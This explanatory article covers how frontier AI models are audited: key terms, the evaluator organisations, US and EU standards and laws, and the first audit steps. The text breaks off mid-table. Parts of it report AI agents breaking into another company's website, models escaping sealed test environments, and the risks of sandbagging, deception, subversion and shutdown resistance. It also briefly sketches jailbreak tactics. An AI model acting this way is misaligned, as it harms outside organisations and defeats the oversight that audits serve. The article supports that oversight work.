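# AI auditors: how frontier models are assessed against standards, and the skills the work requires

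## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated requirements. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with the requirements and reports a conclusion that customers, insurers, investors and governments can use without repeating the work. Much of the method comes from older kinds of inspection, such as financial auditing and product safety testing, but its use on AI is very new. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in their full sense of the word did not yet exist.

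Most of the interest is in frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. Outsiders learn little about how safe such a model is by typing questions into it. Companies may run their most dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers. They withhold some details for good reason, since a full account of how a safeguard works would help someone break it. As models grow more capable, they may also give deceptive answers or underperform on purpose, which would make their answers alone poor evidence. The companies' own publications seldom fill the gap, because they rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company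 softened or withheld a bad result.

### Evaluation, verification, red teaming, audit and certification

Suppose a developer claims that its new model refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon. There are several ways to check this claim, and people in the field often mix up the terms for them.

An evaluation is any procedure that tests or analyses a model and produces evidence about it. For example, an evaluator might send the model several hundred questions that a weapon-builder would ask and count the refusals. That count is a measurement, and nobody has yet decided how many refusals would be good enough.

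Verification is narrower and determines whether one specific claim is true. If the developer writes that a filter screens every conversation for weapons questions, the verifier examines the running system or its records to find out whether the filter is on in every product. Even a verified claim may offer little assurance, because the filter could run everywhere and still catch very little.

Red teaming means attacking the model on purpose. Red teamers might pose as novelists or split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, and they keep going until they get the answer or run out of time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, uses the term "adversarial testing" for structured attempts to get round safeguards with techniques that malicious actors might use. One success disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but a failed attack proves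 much less, since a more skilled or patient attacker might have got through.

An audit can draw on all three, and it adds a criterion, a stated requirement that the auditor judges the evidence against. In the weapons case, this might be the developer's published promise to apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of biological skill. The auditor has to find out whether the model has reached that level, whether the promised safeguards exist, and whether they withstand attack. The auditor then reports whether the company kept its promise and how much of the evidence had to be taken on trust.

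Certification adds a formal statement that a product meets a published standard, often with a mark that the maker may display. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, whose tests manufacturers choose to pay for if buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark. A mark for "refuses to help with weapons" would need an agreed rule on how often a model must refuse, and against what kind of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that technical standards for testing frontier capabilities are still lacking, so even two evaluations of the same ability can be hard to compare.

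Assessments also differ by who carries them out. In auditing generally, a first-party assessment is one a company makes of itself. A second-party assessment comes from someone who does business with the company, typically a customer checking a supplier. For example, a drug manufacturer might test a model's refusals before buying access to it. A third-party assessment comes from an outsider with no stake in the result.

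Not all third-party assessment provides an outside check on the developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions of such assessment. For confirmation, the outsider re-runs or reviews the developer's own tests and reasoning. For robustness, the outsider tests the same safety claims by different methods. For supplementation, outside experts lend the developer skills or extra hands during a busy period. These experts are carrying out part of the developer's own testing, so somebody else would still have to check the result. The Forum says its account does not cover broader AI auditing practices.

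### A definition of frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders rigorously check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities require deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit needs both because a company that claimed almost nothing would pass a check of its claims, and even a long evaluation of its systems could leave open whether it had told the truth.

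The definition also takes in the whole company. A harmless public chatbot is weak evidence about a developer that runs a more capable model internally, or keeps its models on badly defended servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at hardware and at governance (who decides that a model is safe enough, and on what grounds) as well as at the software. They group the risks into four categories:

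- **Intentional misuse**: people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud or large-scale disinformation.
- **Unintended system behaviour**: a system doing serious harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted, for instance by deleting critical files. The category includes models that pursue goals of their own and resist human control.
- **Information security**: theft of user data or of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and sabotage of the model itself.
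- **Emergent social phenomena**: harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

The developer's claim about weapons belongs to the first category, but an auditor would also have to assess the company's security, because someone who stole the weights could retrain the model until it no longer refused.

Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The four categories covered every case except those that did not involve a frontier system, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that caused no significant harm. This is a fair check of how well the list covers past harms, but it cannot show that the list will fit harms nobody has yet recorded. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as the loss of human skills through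 reliance on AI, because these are hard to trace to the conduct of one company.

The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that assess models. Some of the people defining the auditor's job could therefore be hired to do it, and would benefit from the increase in auditing they argue for.

### Cases near the boundary

Most outside assessors have no more access to a model than its ordinary users, as Brundage and colleagues found, but a small number test its capabilities before release. The tester's software sends prompts to the unreleased model through an API, a connection that returns the model's answers and little else. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it lets the outside teams choose their methods. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that testers of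 its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. This testing is useful independent evaluation, but it falls short of an audit because the tester sees the model's answers and not the company behind them, and because no stated requirement defines which scores pass or fail.

Government institutes come closer to carrying out an audit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In some collaborations, government institutes have had access to internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, as well as the API. The institutes don't sell anything to the developers, which helps keep them independent. But developers take part voluntarily, and even a thorough test of one model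 leaves most of the company unexamined.

In early summer 2025 two direct competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, willingness to support misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 over the public API, after Anthropic had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. The Claude models kept to their original instructions well when users tried to override them. They did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's trained-in limits. On questions designed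 to test whether models invent facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time.

OpenAI warned readers not to treat these results as a ranking. One of its tests took hostile prompts that people had found by attacking particular models and replayed them on other models, which could do well and still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The exercise was an exchange of evaluations, and neither company held the other to a stated requirement. Each company also had a stake in the exchange, because its rival was about to publish results on its models. Both companies did publish their findings under their own names, which many commissioned testers do not get to do. Brundage and colleagues found that developers sometimes do not name the outsiders they used.

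In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Bounties can run all year and bring in many people with unusual and useful ideas. But participants look where they expect to find flaws, and nobody is responsible for testing the rest of the model or drawing a conclusion. A lack of reports may mean that the model is sound or that the reward is too small.

A company's internal audit team may know the systems better than any outside auditor could, work to written criteria and deliver a clear verdict, but its members depend on the company whose launch they might delay. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside AI companies to narrow the scope of safety work or sign off early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about manufacturers that certify themselves. An outside auditor can use an internal team's findings as first-party evidence but should check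 them.

### METR, from informal pilots to published reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit known until December 2023 as ARC Evals, is the hardest case. In March 2023 it reported on early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some observers came to think of it as the industry's auditor. METR responded in a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything, and that its work on the two models consisted of "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations".

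The note's first reason is that METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Second, nobody had formally agreed that the findings would influence a decision to release. Third, METR's access was too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI's own system card for GPT-4, the document that describes the model and its testing, confirms that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out a particular ability) and never had the version that OpenAI launched. That version could take in more text at once and solved problems better, so a reassuring result from the earlier one would not necessarily apply to it.

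METR has since changed its work in ways that address several of these points. For its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the replies made it more confident that the measured results were not misleading, though they were still the company's own claims. METR went further that October, when it reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. It was now examining a company's argument about its models, with the models themselves only part of the evidence. For this review, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

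Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. This is slightly at odds with their statement that frontier AI auditing does not yet exist. The two claims are consistent only if a lowest-level audit is a first step toward the goal set out in their full definition.

By May 2026 METR was publishing unfavourable verdicts, which it could not have done under the terms of 2023. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses Anthropic's section on the risks of automated research and development and concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR thought a survey about the use of the model was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

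Auditors' access has also grown, but unevenly. After OpenAI's agents broke into the website of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly like those of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these employees may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

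Whether this makes METR an auditor depends mostly on the criterion it applies. A reviewer who checks whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion applies a real test, but the company chose the conclusion. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes METR's work as risk assessment exercises, model evaluations and reviews of developers' own assessments, and those more modest terms are still accurate. It also states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

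### The organisations in the field

A small group of specialist research organisations, many of them non-profit, are each known for work on a particular kind of danger. METR studies loss of control: how long and how independently a model can work, and whether its developer would notice if it misbehaved. Apollo Research looks for strategic deception, and its *Scheming research* records an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July 2026. Transluce has agreed to study OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and to report what they miss. SecureBio covers biological risks. These organisations also work on different terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio, in the lowest, carries out narrow reviews and needs the company's approval to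 publish, while METR is alone in the highest.

Commercial testers sell similar skills. OpenAI's 2025 survey reply lists Pattern Labs, a security company, alongside METR and Apollo Research. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Much of this work counts as supplementation under the Frontier Model Forum's classification.

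Consulting firms have entered the field with far larger budgets. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged Accenture to work on evaluation, red teaming and tests of safeguards through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, which METR presents as money for ambitious projects. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. The field has also drawn much of its thinking from the accounting profession, including the distinction between error and fraud and lessons from its long record of handling clients' secrets. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and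 Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

Brundage and colleagues recommend leaving the audits mainly to private bodies, while governments set the minimum rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligence, roughly as happens with company accounts. They advise against governments doing all the audits themselves, arguing that most states struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with the companies. They also see a danger in giving any single institution so much power over AI. The plan's weak point is a shortage of qualified auditors: the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can yet do such work rigorously and securely, and that no single one has every skill the four risk categories require.

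### Why demand rose in 2026

Lawmakers had discussed compulsory testing for several years before incidents in summer 2026 made it urgent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered the systems of real organisations. In both cases the public depended on the developer, or on people the developer had given access, to learn what had happened.

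In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Both companies then joined other leading laboratories in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for the organisations that employ evaluators and another that creates a registry of them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation.

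On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and complaints began within two days. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's promise of "employee level" access and describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also judged the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

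## The standards that auditors test against

An evaluator can work on site at OpenAI or Anthropic and still lack a standard to judge the company by. Software auditors met this problem decades ago. In the 1980s American Airlines ran a flight-booking program that other airlines also used, and an audit found that it listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the airline's president did not deny this when Congress investigated and argued that the extra business was the reason for having built the system. Regulators wrote rules to deal with the practice only after the audit.

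### What makes a criterion auditable

Two auditors can independently reach the same verdict only if their criterion specifies five things: the object under test, the test conditions, the measure, the threshold for passing, and the evidence needed to decide whether it was met. "Our models are safe" specifies none of them. A developer could instead promise that a filter will run on every customer conversation with a named model and catch at least 95% of the weapons requests in a test set chosen by outsiders. An auditor could check that promise using the system's logs and one set of test results.

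Real criteria are rarely so complete. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do about them. Under the April 2025 version, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. OpenAI promises stronger safeguards for a model that reaches this level, so an auditor would want to know whether a model has reached it.

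Auditors have to decide what to test, because "the model" could mean several things. The version that customers use is trained to refuse weapons questions, so a test of it would mostly measure the refusals. Someone who stole the model or found a way around its refusals could get more help from it. The auditor therefore has reason to test a version that does not refuse, and must also decide whether to give it web search and other tools.

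The conditions need just as much interpretation. A second-year biology student and an experienced laboratory technician might both count as novices but would get very different results. The auditor also has to decide how much time and money participants get. The comparison with 2021 becomes harder to recreate each year, since ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers and most volunteers will already have learned things from a chatbot.

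OpenAI's definition refers to help "beyond" what people could do anyway. Researchers can estimate this with an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with AI and how well others do it without. No ethics board would let volunteers make a pathogen, so the volunteers work with a harmless organism or write a plan for experts to grade. Success on either task is only indirect evidence about whether someone could make a real weapon.

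The word "meaningful" still has to be interpreted. Suppose 60 volunteers take part in such a study, and 3 of the 30 without AI finish the task, compared with 9 of the 30 with it. The success rate is 10% without AI and 30% with it, but with groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points. An auditor might decide that an increase of more than 10 points is meaningful. This model is then below the High threshold if the rule requires the study to prove an increase of that size, but above it if the rule counts a model as High unless the study rules out such an increase. The framework's wording fits either rule, and a developer that could choose the more lenient one would benefit from running a small study.

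The auditor can deal with much of this by writing down the version, the participants, the task and the decision rule before anyone sees a result, though another competent auditor might still choose differently. A developer can also avoid the question by treating a model as High without proof that it is, as OpenAI did with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The auditor then checks whether the promised safeguards exist and work.

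### Compliance and adequacy

Compliance is whether a company did what it promised or what the law required, and adequacy is whether that was good enough. A developer that promises to give every new model the same chemistry quiz, and has records showing that it always does, is compliant. But a chemist might find that the quiz leaves out the practical steps on which amateurs usually fail, so that a dangerous model and a harmless one would get similar scores. A company can also break its promise and reduce the risk, for example by replacing a promised monthly check with a better, continuous one.

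An auditor can settle most compliance questions from records and interviews. Judging whether a standard is adequate requires specialists and a view on how much risk is acceptable, which is partly political. If auditors check only compliance, companies have a reason to make weaker and vaguer commitments, since these are harder to break.

The main sources of criteria stood as follows in early December 2026.

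| Source of criteria | Status | What it covers | Compliance or adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | Voluntary, but binding on large developers under SB 53 | The company's thresholds and safeguards | Compliance |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | The developer's framework and its models | Both, with the developer as main judge |
| California SB 53 | Binding | A published safety framework; no outside audit | Compliance |
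| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Following the law and the company's own plan | Compliance |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whether internal controls work as intended | Mostly compliance |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers | Risks of a system, by approved auditors | Either |
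| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Proposed | State baseline standards | Both |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Whether safety protocols are rigorous enough | Adequacy |

### Rules built on the developer's own promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all began as voluntary documents. In each, the company names the dangers it watches for and how it will respond as its models become more capable. OpenAI classes capabilities as High or Critical, while Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for each kind of risk. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, so an auditor can check its argument as well as its promises. All three companies revise their frameworks, sometimes substantially, so the auditor has to record which version applied on the date in question.

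California gave these documents legal force in 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the framework must describe the company's governance, its alignment with recognised risk-management standards and its procedures for identifying, assessing and reducing major risks. The company chooses its own tests and thresholds. The state's Attorney General can enforce a civil penalty for noncompliance (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

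State law, as CalMatters summarises it, defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or the actions of an autonomous system. The definition sets a threshold for harm but not for its probability, and no test of a model produces a count of deaths. Under SB 53, someone who works for the developer has to judge what a score on a hacking test implies about the chance of a billion-dollar theft.

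An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the Attorney General. The enacted law does not include that requirement.

Illinois adopted the kind of audit that California had dropped. Its SB 315 largely follows the Californian law and applies to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded a company that sells AI assurance, wrote in The Korea Times that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and that annual audits begin in 2028. They describe the auditor's task as checking whether the company followed its safety plan.

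According to the committee briefing, the Illinois bill as it left the legislature requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe each material deviation and the reason for it, and explain the method and the information reviewed. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given named senior staff the power to carry out the plan. This last item comes closest to testing whether the plan is adequate, since an auditor could find that the named executive cannot actually stop a launch. The listed requirements do not include a judgment on whether the plan itself is strong enough. State officials can read the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

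The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, has a similar limit and no legal force. The National Law Review describes its four layers: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This goes further than reading records, because a control can exist and still fail. But the company decides what its controls are meant to do, so a modest control would pass if it worked as intended. The signatories set no technical standards for the audits, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop some.

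### Rules that reach the question of adequacy

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. At least once a year, it must also review whether the measures in its safety and security framework are still adequate and whether staff have followed them.

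The company carries out that yearly review itself. Independent evaluators test the models, with exceptions such as when a model is as safe as one already assessed, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Few qualified evaluators exist, so the second exception could matter a good deal.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require an independent organisation to find a company's safety protocols rigorous enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Its sponsors are two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Under a discussion draft that the same sponsors released in June, licensed auditors retained twice a year would have both verified compliance and assessed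 the adequacy of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's central phrase is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", and unless legislators or regulators define it with a number or a procedure, each auditor will have to do so.

California came close to writing a separate standard for adequacy into law in 2026. Under the version of SB 813 that legislators considered in July, a seven-member commission would have published minimum compliance standards, which covered what state law already required, and advanced safety standards, for systems that did substantially better. The commission would have had to write criteria for foreseeable misuse, the adequacy of the measures against it, and whether the remaining risk was appropriate to the system's purpose and the people it affected.

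The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and the two standards. The state's Government Operations Agency will instead designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must consider existing standards when it sets the entry criteria, and must convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. Until that work produces standards, the approved auditors' own methods will largely determine what counts as adequate.

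The framework is voluntary, so no developer has to hire such an organisation, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Developers still have an incentive to take part. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case, though not conclusive.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors (full text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it would probably cover an audit of a developer's SB 53 framework. The auditor's report must set out the scope, the results and the documents behind them, and suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate. It must also state whether the company followed its own safety protocols, and disclose anything the auditor could not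 assess and any important gap in access. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which gives them some latitude while few such standards exist.

The law also creates a public registry of auditors. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the registry, more than a year before the law's own deadline. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives both May 2027 and December 2027 for the registry, but 1 May 2027 is the deadline for the agency to publish its criteria for independent verification organisations under SB 813. The order does not change the start date of AB 1405's ban on unregistered audits, 1 January 2029.

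The same order commissioned *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the recommendations that the state released in November. The Government Operations Agency and its outside experts proposed that California, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent testing should take place during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. It would then mainly be the state that decided what was adequate, and auditors would check compliance. Much would still depend on how auditors turned general standards into specific tests.

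Some of the proposals would be easy to audit. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Once the state had defined a critical incident and when the clock starts, an auditor could check compliance from two timestamps. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. This would be harder to audit, because a shutdown that works in a planned drill could fail against a model that is resisting it or has copied itself elsewhere. None of the recommendations was law when Wiblin urged support for them in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, ahead of the legislature's return on 7 December.

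### Standards for companies, tests and reports

Laws usually leave the technical detail to professional standards, and those available to AI auditors cover quite different things.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the company has assigned responsibility, assessed its risks and set up a process for correcting mistakes. A company could hold the certificate and still release a model that helps with weapons, because the standard contains no test of dangerous capabilities. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers process, and is voluntary guidance with no pass mark. CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, deals more directly with models in its draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests and reporting the results. Such guidance can make evaluations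 easier to compare, but it doesn't set a score at which a model counts as too dangerous.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, wrote the standard AEF-1 to cover the relationship between evaluator and developer, not whether the model passes. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in an outside evaluation. An evaluator can use it to refuse an engagement that offers too little access, or to show readers where the arrangement fell short of those conditions.

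STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out what developers should report so that an outside expert can judge the evidence: how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people perform on the same questions. In the worked example above, a report that met STREAM would help a reader see how the developer had interpreted "novice" and "meaningful", but those interpretations could still be wrong.

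Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a more general template in *Audit Cards*. They reviewed 25 earlier works on evaluation and interviewed 10 experts to decide what context a reader needs. The template has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. One useful item is the condition under which the findings expire, such as further training of the model.

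The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one. The average across all items was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on what they had evaluated (1.25), and badly on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). No report received full marks for access. Most of the 20 were developers' own documents, but the seven from outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR and government institutes) all scored zero on payment.

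These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report could earn full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. The researchers also assigned the scores by hand, and several of the reports were never meant to be formal audits. Even so, readers of most of these reports could not tell how much the evaluators had been able to see, which they would need to know before relying on a reassuring result. In California, AB 1405 will require auditors to include gaps in access in their reports, although they have to give those reports only to the company.

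### The dispute over fixed standards

Most people in this debate accept that audits need some standards, but they disagree about how much a standard should specify in advance and who should write it.

The first argument for leaving standards open is that AI changes quickly. According to the National Law Review article, rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and get them tested may last longer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the same problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. On this view, SB 53's strength is that it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can later use to write better rules.

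Standards may also encourage box-ticking. A company that knows which questions an auditor will use can train its model on them, or spend its safety budget on the listed items and neglect the rest. Staufer and colleagues note that companies in AI and other fields have strong incentives to game their audits. Keeping the questions secret would stop a company from training on them, but would do little to stop it from neglecting what isn't on the list.

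While SB 813 still contained the commission, the California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection, that no seven commissioners could have enough expertise to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It pointed to established standards bodies, where thousands of specialists work towards consensus over many years. The point about expertise is fair, and the working groups in the final law partly address it. But a process that takes many years suits AI poorly, because the standards could arrive several generations of models too late.

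Those who want firmer standards worry that if every auditor chooses its own tests and its own meaning of "acceptable", a developer can pick the one with the most lenient method, and that auditor can approve the model in an entirely honest report. The Malackowskis want criteria that are "measurable rather than narrative", and compare the present situation with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers there had to inspect every wagonload until the Board of Trade introduced standard grades, after which a receipt meant the same thing to everyone. Their company would gain from a market for AI assurance, but they are right that readers cannot easily compare reports written to different criteria. The comparison is weaker for the grading itself, because models change between releases in ways that wheat does not between harvests, and they can behave differently when they are being tested.

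More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations used the need for standards as an argument against an earlier version of AB 1405. They wrote that courts, shareholders and the public needed clear standards before they could rely on an audit, and that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent". The Chamber could consistently hold that view and also oppose a small state commission if it wanted other bodies to write the standards. Together, though, the two positions would in practice delay compulsory audits until those bodies had finished.

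One way to keep standards from going out of date is for legislators to set in law which harms matter, what access auditors get and what a report must contain, and to leave the choice of tests to people who can revise them every few months. California's November proposals divide the work in roughly this way. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and under SB 53 the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year. The arrangement is sensible, but auditors would still have discretion, because they would have to turn agreed goals into particular tests, and most of the difficult choices in the OpenAI example came up at that step.

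Defenders of flexible standards can argue that disclosure limits this discretion. If auditors publish their methods and decision rules, other experts can see when they have chosen an easy test. STREAM and Audit Cards both rest on this idea, but it works only if outsiders can read the reports. The public in Illinois will see only a summary of each audit, and the signatories of the White House Accord do not have to publish anything.

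Anthropic's position has moved towards firmer rules. In 2024 the company wrote that it was not obvious which standards would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was to build a trial testing regime. By June 2026 its chief executive wanted mandatory tests in four areas of risk, and a government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed them. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft partly because they have detailed standards to judge it against. When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, auditors will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial accounting.

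## How an audit is carried out, from access to report

AI auditors can borrow the order of their work from older kinds of audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a workflow in which the auditor agrees a scope, secures access, gathers and analyses evidence, and reports. Suppose a developer is about to release a model and claims that it is below the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons, and that a filter screens every customer conversation for weapons requests. An outside auditor has a few weeks to find out whether both claims are true.

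### Agreeing the scope and the claims

An auditor first restates the developer's claims so that evidence could disprove them. Apollo Research did this for an assessment it agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, which will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims: training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can check the second claim by running strong tests, but it needs records to check the third because that claim concerns past events.

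An auditor can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For instance, the developer might use its filter on the public chatbot but not on a preview version for a business partner, or relax the filter a week after the audit. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every version in use, and the contract should let the auditor widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

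Next, the auditor describes step by step how the harm could happen. For the biological claim, someone without training has to reach a version of the model that will answer, get correct advice, and carry it out in a laboratory. Specialists identify the bottleneck, the step that stops most people, and the auditor checks whether the developer's tests measure help with that step. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) cites a test of pathogen knowledge as an example, which may measure only general microbiology knowledge.

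### Securing access

Developers can grant several kinds of access, and each helps with a different question.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
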